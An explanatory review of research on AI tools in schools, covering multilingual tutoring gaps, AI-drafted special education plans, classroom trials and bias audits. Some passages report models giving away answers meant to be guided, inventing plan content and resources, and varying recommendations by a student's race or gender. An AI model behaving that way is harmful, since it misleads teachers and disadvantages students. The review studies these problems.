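AI teaching tools tend to be less reliable for students who work in a language with little text on the web, and they can hide how much trouble a weaker student is having. They also save special education teachers hours of paperwork and let beginners ask questions in their own language. Most of the evidence on languages comes from simulated students. The evidence on disabled students is mostly about the documents their teachers write, so it is weak evidence of what the students learn.

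### Tutoring in seven languages

*Multilingual Performance Biases of Large Language Models in Education* (Gupta, Pal Chowdhury et al., 2025) tested six models from 2024 and early 2025 in English, Hindi, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu, Ukrainian and Czech. In one task, the models chose which of four misconceptions explained a student's wrong maths answer. Language made little difference. With instructions in English, every model chose correctly at least 85% of the time in every language, compared with 94–98% in English.

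Tutoring depended much more on language. Each model guided a simulated student through a maths problem. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of conversations in which the student reached the right answer and the share in which the student did so before the tutor revealed it. This mean stays close to the lower of the two shares.

| Language | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Command A | Mistral Large | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
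|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95 | 97 | 93 | 96 | 82 | 22 |
| Arabic | 91 | 90 | 84 | 87 | 75 | 24 |
| Ukrainian | 91 | 92 | 81 | 91 | 72 | 24 |
| Hindi | 91 | 93 | 72 | 88 | 74 | 24 |
| Farsi | 86 | 81 | 77 | 78 | 66 | 29 |
| Telugu | 50 | 40 | 59 | 41 | 3 | 28 |
| Czech | 44 | 44 | 70 | 22 | 3 | 17 |

GPT-4o scored low in Czech largely because it gave answers away, which it did in 32.5% of Czech conversations compared with 2.5% of English ones. Gemini rarely gave answers away in Telugu, but its student reached the right answer only 61% of the time. Claude gave the answer away in 84% of its English conversations, so its low scores reflect a general weakness rather than a language gap.

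The simulated student was a weaker LLM, and some of the drop may come from its own poor Czech or Telugu. The amount of text on the web probably matters too. Telugu has about 96 million speakers but makes up 0.02% of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, while English makes up 42.8%. Hindi makes up only 0.20%, though, and results in Hindi were much better than in Czech or Telugu. The researchers also read the Czech conversations and found that the models switched between formal and informal language so often that it was distracting.

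The language of the instructions also mattered. When the researchers translated the instructions into Telugu, Mistral's accuracy at spotting misconceptions in Telugu fell from 90% to 36%, while GPT-4o's barely changed. On another task, choosing the right comment for a wrong answer, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 45% to 14%, which is worse than guessing. A teacher in Hyderabad who writes her request in Telugu may therefore get worse material than a colleague who writes it in English and asks for a reply in Telugu. The researchers used machine translation and checked the results, but clumsy wording may still explain part of the drop.

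### Correcting a learner's English

Current models correct the grammar of learners' English almost perfectly. Šekrst and Kovačić (2026), in *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind*, gave six models 20 sentences with mistakes typical of biotechnology students. Every model fixed at least 38 of the 39 grammar errors. The models did worse at catching everyday phrases used in place of technical terms, such as "heart and blood vessel diseases" for "cardiovascular diseases". Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro caught 15 of 19 such phrases, the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 5, and the older GPT-4o caught 2.

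GPT-4o caught 17 of 18 terms when the prompt named the subject, the topic and the expected style, up from 4 of 18 with a general prompt. Only five sentences tested vocabulary, so the exact figures could easily change. But the pattern puts learners at a disadvantage, because a student who doesn't know that a field has its own word for something is unlikely to ask for it.

When the researchers pasted their sentences into ordinary ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-5.2, it returned corrected versions with no explanation. A student who copies a corrected sentence hands in better English but may not have learned anything.

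### What Korean students kept

For *When Scaffolding Breaks*, Myung, Lim and colleagues (2026) followed 157 eighth-graders with varying levels of English at a South Korean middle school as they wrote English essays in class with a chatbot called WriteAid. At their teacher's request, the chatbot gave hints instead of finished sentences. In autumn 2024, when it ran on GPT-4o mini, the students who agreed to share their data built 632 sentences with its help. They put 309 of these sentences (48.9%) into their essays unchanged, and 82.3% of those 309 were grammatical.

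Two to three weeks later, the students wrote about the same topic without help. High performers correctly reused 65.8% of the sentences they had built with the chatbot, middle performers 37.8% and low performers 14.0%. Yet 86.2% of the low performers' sentences had been grammatical when they wrote them with the chatbot, so their classwork had looked as good as other students'.

These figures exaggerate how much the groups differed beforehand, because the researchers grouped students by their scores on that later essay. A student who remembered good sentences was more likely to end up in the top group. The study also had no comparison class without the chatbot, and weaker students might have forgotten just as much of what a teacher or dictionary gave them.

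The hints suited high performers best. These students mostly wanted a word translated or an answer confirmed. Low performers more often asked for whole or partial sentences, and when the chatbot replied with another hint, many kept answering "I don't know". Middle and low performers expressed confusion or annoyance about three times as often as high performers. The chatbot also sometimes misinterpreted students who left out the subject of a sentence, as is common in Korean.

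The teacher had more time to walk around the room and said that more students finished their work. But quiet students asked her even fewer questions than before, and four or five students in each class of about 26 took up most of her attention. She used to stop the class for a short lesson when several students asked about the same thing. Now that students took many of their questions to the chatbot, she found it harder to tell what the class didn't understand.

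### Do a learner's mistakes make a model more biased?

*Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) added mistakes that learners of English often make, such as wrong prepositions, verb forms and spellings, to standard bias tests. In one test, a model must identify whom a pronoun refers to in a sentence with two occupations. The bias score is the model's accuracy when the answer fits a gender stereotype minus its accuracy when the answer contradicts one.

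Learners typically make errors in 10–20% of their words. At a 10% error rate, the gap grew by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points in the five models tested, and at 20% by 2.6 to 4.4 points. One test sentence was "The carpenter stopped the housekeeper and helped him." Mistral Small, one of the five, always correctly identified "him" as the housekeeper. After the researchers added errors, it chose the carpenter eight times out of ten, and one reply gave the reason that "housekeeper" usually refers to a woman. When they changed "him" to "her" and kept the same errors, it was right every time.

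The researchers conclude that a model relies more on stereotypes when errors make a sentence harder to follow. In a further experiment that supports this, they trained one model on text with similar errors, and its bias then rose less when they added mistakes. The effect was clearest for gender and inconsistent for race and religion. The errors were artificial, the models were open ones of modest size, and none of the tests involved a teaching task. Still, a tool that summarises a learner's story about a nurse and an engineer could mix up who did what, and this would be more likely if the story contained spelling mistakes.

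### Drafting an individualized education program

U.S. federal law requires an individualized education program (IEP) for disabled students in special education. Teachers and the family agree on goals for the year and on the teaching and services the student will get. An IEP can run to 50 pages, according to GovTech. Bateman writes in *An Algorithm Can't Know a Child* that before Congress passed the underlying law in 1975, schools excluded some disabled children entirely and gave many others little meaningful teaching.

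In the Center for Democracy & Technology's survey, 57% of special education teachers said they had used AI to help with IEPs or similar support plans in 2024–25, up from 39% the year before. Education Week (2025) reports that the sample included 275 such teachers. Among other things, they used AI to find trends in a student's progress, summarise plans and choose accommodations, according to Disability Scoop's *Concerns Raised As Teachers Increasingly Use AI To Write IEPs* (2025). Some of these uses are much riskier than summarising, where a teacher can check the result against the original. More worryingly, NPR's *Overworked and understaffed* (2026) reports that 15% of teachers relied on AI entirely to develop IEPs.

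A short prompt is risky because the model has to make up whatever the teacher leaves out. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* includes a Khanmigo test in which recommendations changed with the student's race. The researcher filled in the tool's four-box form with a third-grade maths class, the student's race, "struggling in class" and "good at sports", but no test result or disability. Khanmigo still wrote a full plan each time.

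About 62% of the 69 plans proposed sports-themed lessons, probably because sport was the only strength in the prompt. About 70% included training for school staff, which doesn't belong in a child's IEP. Another six plans ignored the prompt and dealt with sixth-grade reading. The researcher got different plans for the same child just by adding spaces to the boxes. The researcher deliberately wrote poor prompts for a 2024 tool, so the results show what a hurried teacher might get rather than a careful one.

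AI drafts are better when the model starts with detailed information. In a 2025 study led by Danielle Waterfield of the University of Virginia, experienced special education teachers wrote goals from a student's profile, then had ChatGPT draft goals from the same profile. Edutopia's *Staying Human While Using AI for IEPs* (2026) reports no statistically significant difference between the two sets on six qualities, including clarity and measurability. An earlier trial randomly assigned 22 new special education teachers to write goals for autistic children with or without ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group wrote higher-rated goals in less time, according to *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026).

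Both studies rated the wording of the goals and didn't track whether children met them. "By June, Sam will read 18 of 20 common words correctly" is clear and measurable, but it is useless if Sam can already read 40, which only somebody who knows Sam would notice. Ariana Aboulafia, who led the Center's report, told NPR that AI built on pattern recognition is to some extent "inherently incompatible with a process that legally requires individualization". That seems too strong when a teacher supplies the facts and checks the result, but it fits the 15% well.

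More detailed prompts also put students' privacy at greater risk. Education Week warns that teachers break privacy laws if they put data such as test results into unsecured tools. Casey Celeste, a teacher interviewed by Edutopia, tells ChatGPT everything she knows about a child except the name and other identifying details. But in a small school, a detailed description of the only nonverbal seven-year-old could still identify the child. A district that pays for a secure tool can reduce this risk, so students in poorer districts may get either material made from less detailed prompts or weaker privacy protection.

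### How an easier text can lose the lesson

Teachers also adapt what disabled students and English learners read. A tool that lowers the reading level of a text can remove some of the lesson along with the difficult words. Suppose a history text contains this sentence:

"The National Assembly abolished feudal privileges because peasants were burning manor houses."

The Flesch-Kincaid formula puts it at about grade 15.6. A tool might rewrite it as:

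"Farmers were burning big houses. The Assembly ended the nobles' special rights."

This version scores about 6.4 and both sentences are true, but it omits the word "feudal" and the claim that the first event led to the second. Joining the two sentences with "so" would raise the score to about 8.5. A tool that aims for grade 6 and checks its drafts with such a formula therefore gets closer to its target by leaving out "so", the word that shows why the second event happened. If the test includes a question about why the Assembly acted, students who read the easier version will have to guess.

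Students who could have understood the original idea lose the most when a text is simplified. A girl who studied the French Revolution in Spanish before moving to Chicago may need help with the word "manor", but not with cause and effect. A dyslexic boy could listen to the original sentence instead of reading a simpler one. After a year of easier texts, both students would have met fewer of the terms and arguments that their classmates know. The tool may also simplify text without being asked, since GPT-4o in the audits wrote simpler explanations when the prompt only described a student as disabled.

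A teacher can ask for the original text with a short glossary and a first question to guide the reading. To check a levelled text, she can list the ideas and terms the test will cover and see whether the text still includes them, since a reading score doesn't measure this.

### Translation and quick adaptation

AI can give a whole class some kinds of help that were hard to offer before. In the Korean study, about 58% of the students' messages were wholly or partly in Korean. A student who knew half of an English sentence could write the rest in Korean and ask for help with that part without raising a hand. A teacher with 26 students can't answer every such question, and many teachers elsewhere don't speak their students' first languages.

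Translating a worksheet is also quick, but the result may be harder to read. Gupta, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues translated their maths questions and comments with a commercial service. They read some of the translations and found them decent but harder to follow than the English. A newly arrived student could work from such a translation, but a poor mark might reflect the wording rather than the student's maths.

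The best-documented benefit of AI for disabled students is that it saves their teachers time. Celeste says a solid IEP used to take her four to six hours and now takes less than half that. *How AI Tools Halved This District's IEP Prep Time* (Peetz Stephens, 2026) reports a similar saving across a US district. Mary Acebu, a special education teacher in California, told NPR that she gives the time she saves on paperwork to her students, including an eighth-grader who couldn't read at the start of seventh grade and now can. It is unknown how much of that progress is due to AI, and teachers who volunteer for interviews are probably more enthusiastic than most.

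ChatGPT helps Celeste with more than paperwork. Many of her students don't speak, and ordinary materials assume that a child can say or write the answer. She tells ChatGPT what a child can do and asks how to check whether the child knows the letters. It suggests several activities, which she tries with the child.

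## What happened when real classrooms used it?

In school trials, AI saved teachers time and helped students learn when it was used as a closely supervised maths tutor. It also hurt some students whose teachers used it to prepare lessons. In Sierra Leone, students who were already good at maths gained most, and in Turkey the students harmed had weaker teachers. All the trials used models from 2025 or earlier.

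### Planning lessons in England

Teachers who praise AI in interviews usually chose to use it, a source of bias that randomised trials avoid by assigning AI use by chance. Roy, Poet and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, report on a ten-week trial with 259 science teachers at 68 English schools in summer 2024. In the last five weeks, teachers with ChatGPT and a short guide to using it spent 56.2 minutes a week preparing science lessons for Years 7 and 8 (ages 11–13), compared with 81.5 minutes for teachers asked not to use generative AI. An expert panel compared samples of both groups' resources without knowing how the teachers had made them, and found no evidence of a difference in quality.

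The ChatGPT group mostly used it for one or two activities in a lesson, such as writing a quiz, so the trial provides little evidence about lessons written entirely by a chatbot.

A later trial, in autumn 2025, tested Aila with 464 primary teachers. Aila is a lesson planner from Oak National Academy, which publishes free lessons for English schools. It is built on GPT-4o and retrieves similar lessons from Oak's collection to show the teacher, according to *Oak National Academy*, the UK government's record of the tool. Teachers who could use Aila spent two and a half hours a week on preparation, while those who couldn't spent three hours and 19 minutes, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter*. The comparison group could use other AI tools.

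The Aila group's resources were no worse than the comparison group's. But the same charity reports in *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend* that teachers used Aila for only about 7% of their lessons, which makes the 49-minute saving surprisingly large. If a primary teacher gives 25 lessons a week, 7% is fewer than two lessons, and Aila would have to save about 28 minutes on each. The comparison teachers spent only about eight minutes preparing an average lesson. The saving makes sense if teachers used Aila only for the few lessons they had to plan from scratch. Otherwise, some of it may come from how teachers filled in their weekly diaries, since they knew which group they were in.

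Teachers who were new to the job or less sure of their subject benefited most from Aila, but they may also find it hardest to spot problems in a generated plan. Neither English trial measured what pupils learned, so neither can show whether these teachers' pupils gained or lost.

### Turkish students whose teachers got an AI tool

In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth (2026) measured students' results in a trial with 193 teachers and 2,816 students at a chain of private middle and high schools in Turkey in spring 2025. For ten weeks, some teachers had a GPT-4o assistant that followed the national curriculum, while the others taught as usual.

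Students whose teachers had the assistant found their courses less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Their intrinsic motivation (wanting to learn something for its own sake) was 0.11 standard deviations lower. That would move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The difference was larger when the teacher had used AI heavily before the trial.

Average exam results didn't change, but the effects differed by teacher. *Efficient ≠ Good*, Kirschner's commentary on the paper, reports that exam scores fell by 0.129 SD and confidence by 0.183 SD among students of lower-performing teachers. Students of stronger teachers showed no reliable harm and perhaps a small gain. If 40% of the students lost 0.13 SD and the other 60% gained 0.05 SD, the average change would be about −0.02 SD, too small for a trial of this size to distinguish from zero.

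The researchers classed teachers as lower-performing if their students had lower marks before the trial. Students can also have low marks because they started behind, so the losses may have been due as much to the students as to the teachers. The exams were also too easy for some students, who scored near the top whatever their teacher did. That could have hidden gains or losses among the strongest students.

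According to Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, Sungu suspects that scores fell because weaker teachers use what the AI writes as it is, while strong teachers treat it as a first draft. About two thirds of the teachers' conversations with the assistant were requests for material such as lecture notes, homework and exams, and the median conversation had two prompts. By comparison, the US teachers who rewrote maths problems with GPT-4o needed about four prompts for a single problem. But the median covers all the Turkish teachers, so it doesn't show whether the weaker ones edited less. Teachers could also have edited the material in a word processor, which the logs wouldn't record.

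The researchers didn't observe lessons or examine the material. The scores could have been lowered by factual errors, dull worksheets, or teachers who understood a topic less well because they hadn't prepared it themselves. Teachers in the control group could use any other AI tool, and if many did, the trial probably understates the difference AI makes compared with using none.

The teachers didn't clearly see a problem. On average, their opinion of whether AI helps students learn stayed the same. Teachers who had used AI more before the trial became more pessimistic about it, and those who had used it less became more optimistic.

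Kirschner argues that poorer students will suffer most, because they are more likely to have weak teachers and less likely to have a tutor or well-read parents to make up for poor teaching. That is plausible, but the trial didn't record family income, and all its students went to private schools.

### A maths tutor with a human checking every message

The trial in which LearnLM drafted messages for tutors gave students something closer to a private tutor. Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi (*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 2025) worked with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools, who used Eedi's online maths platform for an hour a week as part of their normal lessons.

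When a student got the first question on a topic wrong, the platform offered help. 91 students, chosen at random, always got a short written hint about their mistake. The other 74 got a live chat, and for each chat the platform picked either a human tutor or LearnLM with a human tutor who checked each draft message and could send, edit or replace it. This table shows how often students then answered correctly.

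| What the student answered next | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a tutor checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question again | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| The first question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row matters most because it shows how often students solved a new problem without help. Their success rate was 5.5 percentage points higher with supervised LearnLM than with human tutors alone, but the 95% credible interval is from 1.4 points lower to 12.4 points higher. The estimated probability that LearnLM was better is 93.6%. Its ten-point lead over written hints is much more certain.

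Tutors sent 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged. After the trial, they reviewed the drafts they had edited or replaced and found five factual errors. They did not review the drafts sent unchanged, which may also have contained errors, so the 0.1% error rate is a minimum. LearnLM also had an easier task than most chatbots because the platform gave it the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it. The researchers say the result is limited evidence for subjects such as history and literature.

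Students on this platform got tutoring when they made mistakes, so those who made more mistakes got more help. Among the children using Gemini with Scratch, by contrast, those who made the most mistakes were the most exposed to its failures. LearnLM's instructions also changed with the student's predicted score: brief, simple language for students likely to score below 50%, and help with advanced concepts for those likely to score 80% or more. This adapts the tutoring to evidence about the student's maths rather than to a label.

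Tutors edited drafts most often to change the pace, which accounted for 44.3% of edits. They said LearnLM kept asking questions after students had lost patience. Without a tutor to step in, the students who found maths hardest or disliked it most would probably have been the ones who gave up, but the trial did not include an unsupervised chatbot for comparison.

Eedi has since started a larger trial with 1,525 students at ten UK schools, which it announced in *Launched*. The trial will run for 12 weeks and use a separate standardised maths test.

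### Gemini in Sierra Leone

*Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM Team and Fab AI, 2026) reports a trial of a tutor that worked without a human checking each message, though teachers ran the lessons. The trial took place from October to December 2025 in 12 government-supported schools in Port Loko District, with 1,763 students in 48 maths classes. It tested Gemini's Guided Learning feature, which asks questions that lead a student towards an answer. Half the classes in each school and grade, chosen at random, used the feature in about half their maths lessons for eight weeks. Students used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first six weeks and then Gemini 3.0 Pro.

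The teacher introduced each lesson, students worked in pairs on a shared device, and the class discussed the results. An outside company wrote and scored the maths tests without knowing which students had used Gemini.

Students in the Gemini classes scored 0.258 SD higher, enough to move a typical student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. Some students gained much more than others, as the table shows. The estimates for stronger and weaker students assume that the gain rises linearly with a student's starting score.

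| Students | Estimated effect on maths scores |
|---|---|
| One SD above the average at the start | +0.45 SD |
| Average at the start | +0.25 SD |
| One SD below the average at the start | +0.06 SD |
| Grade 8 | +0.35 SD |
| Grade 7 | −0.08 SD |
| Girls | +0.31 SD |
| Boys | +0.23 SD |

A student who started well behind therefore gained almost nothing from the lessons, and the gap in the class widened. The grade 7 result is less certain because it comes from only 16 classes. Both grades also took the same test, and older students probably scored higher on it at the start, so part of the advantage for strong students could be an advantage for grade 8.

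The researchers suspect that motivation, reading and experience with computers hold weaker students back. Reading seems less likely, since students' reading scores at the start made no clear difference to their gains. Working in pairs may be another cause. Several teachers said they put a strong student with a weak one, and the strong one may have done more of the thinking. The researchers couldn't check this because two students shared each device, so conversations couldn't be matched with individual test scores.

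One teacher said that struggling readers called for help from all over the room. Another described Gemini switching to Krio, Sierra Leone's most widely spoken language, in a lesson on indices. The researchers analysed 113,344 messages and found that Gemini gave a direct solution in only 2.1% of the messages it sent. They studied how Gemini taught and did not publish an error rate.

The pattern can be different when students use AI on their own. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, estimate that AI use lowered Chinese secondary students' entrance-exam scores by at least 18%, with the full effect appearing after about two years. High achievers and boys lost more. The losses were concentrated among the 80% or so of AI users who finished homework unusually fast and got high marks for it, which suggests that the AI was doing the work. The study wasn't a classroom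 trial, so other differences between students may explain part of the loss. The stronger students who can gain most from AI in a teacher-run lesson can also lose most when it does their homework.

### Did a writing assistant pass on gender bias?

Higher scores don't rule out bias in the material. In *Unraveling Downstream Gender Bias from Large Language Models*, Wambsganss, Su and colleagues (2023) tested whether bias in a model ends up in what people write. They asked 179 people recruited online to review the same business plan in German. Forty wrote without help. The others saw suggestions for their next sentence from GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and could accept one by pressing a key. The researchers also included 52 university students who had written peer reviews in class with advice from older, non-LLM software.

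One of their measures compares how often a word appears near male terms, such as "he", and near female terms:

bias = ln(the word's share of the text near male terms ÷ its share near female terms)

If "ambitious" made up 2% of the words near male terms and 1% of those near female terms, its score would be ln 2, or about 0.69. A score of 0 means the word is equally common near both. The researchers found no significant difference in gender bias between the reviews people wrote with LLM suggestions and those they wrote without them.

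Wambsganss and colleagues present this as a case where a model's bias doesn't transfer to students. But the same tests found no bias in the suggestions either, so the writers had no measurable bias to pick up. The experiment instead shows that a biased model can give unbiased suggestions for some tasks, since the GPT-2 model had biased associations between words internally. Reviewing a business plan gives little reason to mention men or women. Training GPT-2 and GPT-3 further on about 12,000 student reviews, drawn largely from a collection that earlier work had found to be unbiased, may also have helped keep the suggestions unbiased.

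A stronger test would ask people to write about a character or a career with suggestions the researchers know to be biased, as Li and colleagues did with factual errors. The writers in the online groups also averaged about 30 years old, so the result may not apply to children.

### Why the trials can't confirm or dismiss the audits

Unlike the audits with invented students, the classroom trials involve real students, but the researchers randomise access to a tool, not the content of its material. The Turkish trial compared teachers who had an assistant with teachers who didn't. If the assistant had written worse feedback for one group of students, this comparison couldn't have separated that harm from the tool's other effects on their scores.

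Comparing groups of students could offer clues, but few trials report results by race, first language or disability. *Teaching with Gemini* breaks its results down by gender, age, grade, and maths and reading scores, but not by home language or disability. At the UK schools in the LearnLM trial, 2–11% of students spoke English as an additional language. If the 74 students in the tutoring group were typical of their schools, between one and eight of them would be in this group, far too few to tell whether the tutor served such students well.

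Even results from larger groups can be inconclusive. In Sierra Leone, girls' estimated gain was 0.083 SD larger than boys', with a standard error of 0.093, so the true difference could be anywhere from 0.10 SD in the boys' favour to 0.27 SD in the girls'. That range includes differences as large as Gemini's average effect.

Biased material would probably have a smaller effect than this. If it reduced one group's gain from Gemini by a tenth, or about 0.026 SD, a trial that randomly gave students from that group either biased or neutral material would need about 23,000 of them in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the loss. Adjusting for earlier test scores would reduce that number, but the trial would still be much larger than any of these. A trial with a few hundred students that finds no harm therefore can't rule out the effects that audits suggest.

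Eedi's instructions to LearnLM included each student's first name, the kind of hint that changed LLM tutors' behaviour in Zhao and colleagues' physics audit. Comparing LearnLM's drafts for students with different names who made the same mistake on the same question would show whether the effect appears with real students. Comparing the messages that the human tutors finally sent would show whether their editing removed it.

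Feedback on essays would be easier to test because students can act on it the same day. In each group, a teacher's tool could write comments with school records in the prompt for half the students and without them for the other half. All the students would then revise their essays, and markers who didn't know which kind of comments each student had received would score the revisions. If the students whose records were in the prompt improved their arguments less, the trial would have measured harm from including the records.

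## What reduces errors and bias, and what do the rules require?

Giving the AI checked source documents and better instructions reduces errors in the material it generates, but does little about bias. Schools can reduce bias by keeping students' identities out of prompts, but to find it they have to compare the output for many students. Teacher review, the usual safeguard, misses many errors and can't show differences between groups. In the European Union, the strictest legal duties will cover marking but not most lesson planning, and they don't start until December 2027.

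### Leaving out who the student is

Leaving a student's race, income or disability out of a prompt gives the model less information to stereotype from. In the Stanford essay experiment, stated descriptions of the student changed the feedback far more than names or the writers' real backgrounds did, so much of the measured effect should disappear when prompts don't state the student's group.

Leaving student details out of a prompt doesn't remove proxies such as informal language, which can still affect a model's output, and a school's learning-management system may pass on records that the teacher never typed.

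Teachers still have to give the tool some information, or every student gets the same generic comments. Describing a skill is safer than using a label, but only if the description is specific. For example, "gives examples but doesn't explain them" points the model to something in the work, unlike "low-achieving". Nobody seems to have tested whether students revise their essays better when the prompt describes a skill, so this advice is based only on the audits.

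### Asking for a better lesson

In *Pedagogical Biases in AI-Powered Educational Tools*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4, MagicSchool and SchoolAI to generate 90 eighth-grade lesson plans, five from each tool on each of six topics in maths, science and history. The plans mostly kept the teacher in control, and the most common kind of classroom talk was rote repetition. Dialogue, in which students work towards a shared understanding, hardly appeared.

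The researchers then built their own generator, which sent GPT-4 the same requests along with a definition of student agency, meaning students' capacity to set goals and direct their own learning. The resulting plans scored significantly higher in all three subjects. They relied less on teacher-led quizzes and let students choose research topics and how to present their work. GPT-4 could therefore write lessons that were less teacher-centred than its default ones.

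However, the researchers scored the plans with the same framework they had put in the prompt, so they had in effect given the model the marking scheme. Nobody taught the lessons either.

Prompts may work better when they define the quality a teacher wants instead of just naming it, since asking for "highly interactive" civics lessons or "culturally relevant" biology questions often did little to deepen them. A teacher who wants Phillis Wheatley in a lesson on the Declaration of Independence may therefore get better results by naming her, but that only helps teachers who already know about her. A company could put such requirements in its tool's hidden instructions, so that they apply even when a teacher wouldn't think to ask for them.

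### Working from checked documents

Grounding means giving an LLM checked documents to work from, so that it doesn't rely on its training alone. It should help most with facts that few texts record, because the model can copy them instead of guessing. It also gives the model real materials to recommend. *An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans* (2025) reports that Powell and Courchesne found in 2024 that generated lesson plans could include factual errors and made-up resources.

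Common Sense Media recommends using AI to build on established curricula instead of starting from scratch. Aila builds on Oak's lessons, though its English trial didn't compare Aila with and without them.

Grounding doesn't guarantee accuracy, because the model may apply a supplied fact to the wrong question. In Munich, GPT-4 had the lecturers' solutions and still used the wrong numbers in the quartile task.

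Grounded material also omits whatever its source documents omit. If a textbook leaves out the 1924 law that made Indigenous Americans citizens, a tool that works only from that textbook will leave it out for every class. A grounded tool could also still respond to a student's label by giving that student a simpler version of the same checked chapter.

Instructions can reduce errors without any new documents, as the EduWild wrapper did.

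### Helping students doubt an answer

In their follow-up experiment, Li and colleagues tested shorter replies and a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty. The shorter replies helped learners notice errors in logic, but didn't lead them to consult other sources more often. The comparison wasn't fully randomised, so differences between the learners may explain some of these results.

With the constant expressions of uncertainty, learners adopted fewer wrong answers, but these expressions don't show which answers are wrong. If a chatbot gets 5 answers in 100 wrong and hedges all 100, a student who checks 20 at random will find one error on average. Many students would stop checking, or stop using the chatbot. Warnings mainly on doubtful answers would be more useful, but the model would have to identify those answers.

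Warning people that an AI makes mistakes can also help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment, unrelated to school, in which about 200 people classified samples with biased AI advice. In the group that got a warning, 93% later said they had noticed errors, compared with 82% of the others, and the warned group picked up less of the bias. People who followed the biased advice more closely also rated it as more helpful, which is a reason not to judge a tool by how much its users like it.

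Students can also practise on planted errors. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), children wrote instructions for their own chatbots, and a second model graded the instructions for clarity, specific limits and coherence. If any grade was low, the system rewrote the chatbot's reply to be wrong but still fluent, with no sign of the change on the screen. The rewriting stopped once the child improved the instructions.

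Children need to see errors to learn to spot them, but this design could also teach them that good instructions make answers correct. The EduWild chatbots made errors even though college teachers had written their instructions.

### Automated checks

*Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025) describes software that reviews AI-written feedback before students see it. When the developers only described the criteria in a prompt, the software's assessments agreed poorly with those of human judges on the finer points of quality. Training it on examples that people had labelled improved the agreement. Like an automatic marker, the software could also learn those people's biases.

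Peng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Bias Assessment in AI-Generated Educational Content Using CEAT Framework*, tried to detect bias directly. Their method uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent how a word is used in its sentence. It compares a word's similarity to two sets of traits, A and B, such as words about discipline and words about creativity:

s = average similarity to set A − average similarity to set B

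Effect size = (average s for one group's words − average s for the other's) ÷ standard deviation of s

If words for Chinese students average 0.10 on this scale, words for American students average −0.05, and the standard deviation is 0.3, the effect size is 0.5. This counts as medium, and it means that the text associates Chinese students more strongly with discipline.

Choosing the words by hand is slow, so the researchers had GPT-4o choose them. They developed the method on ten AI-generated lesson scripts for training tutors, many of them biased, and then compared GPT-4o's word lists with human ones on four other texts. The bias scores from the two sets of lists had a correlation of 0.993. A correlation based on four points is weak evidence, and three of the four scores were below 0.2, the usual threshold for even a small effect. On the text with the least bias, the score from GPT-4o's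 list was less than half the score from the human list (0.019 against 0.043).

The correlation also shows only that GPT-4o can replace the people who choose the words, not that the score matches what a student would find unfair. The method doesn't correct any bias it finds.

One of the generated courses shows why such a check would still be useful. In its profiles of successful students, Li Wei from China is precise and disciplined, Sarah Thompson from the United States is independent, creative and a good leader, and Michael Jensen from Germany is good at hands-on work. Each description is a compliment, so a teacher who read only one profile would find nothing to correct.

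### Comparing many students before buying a tool

A district can run its own audit before it adopts a tool. Staff could start from a real essay or behaviour description and measure something specific in the tool's output, such as the number of corrections or the share of plans that include small-group teaching.

An audit of about 15 plans per group would usually be enough to detect a gap as large as the one between white and Black students in the 2024 Khanmigo test. Detecting smaller gaps can take hundreds of plans per group, which is too many to read by hand, so the companies are in a better position to look for them.

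The audit has to cover the finished product, because training a model to teach can shift its bias. The district has to repeat the audit whenever the company changes the model.

### Can teachers catch the errors?

Many educators interviewed for *Don't Forget the Teachers* (2025) said they limited the risk of hallucinations by using LLMs only for material they could read before students did. This is safer than having students use a chatbot on their own, provided the teacher does read the material. Common Sense Media found that many platforms make it too easy to send material straight to a class.

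The largest test of how well teachers catch errors was a randomised experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers, reported in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026). Each teacher saw one piece of student work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong, and then gave their own mark. A list beside the work showed whether each of its five parts was right or wrong, so teachers could easily work out the correct mark. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggested mark was too harsh or too generous, and whether it was labelled as coming from a colleague or an AI system.

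| Suggested mark of 5 was | Correct mark | Average miss, "colleague" label | Average miss, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too generous | 2 | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

A teacher who accepted the suggested mark unchanged would have been off by 3 points, so teachers corrected some of the error but far from all of it, whoever they thought had suggested the mark. No group marked the work without a suggestion, so some of the remaining gap may reflect teachers' own views about fair marks.

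When the suggested mark was too harsh, the AI label increased the error in teachers' marks by 0.3 points, or 22%, after the researchers adjusted for teachers' subject, region and other characteristics. This effect appeared mainly among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, though the differences between these groups and other teachers were uncertain. The label made no significant difference when the suggested mark was too generous.

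This pattern matters for fairness because a biased AI marker can mark some students too harshly. If a tool marks down Japanese speakers' essays or informal language, teachers may be more likely to leave the low mark than if a colleague had given it.

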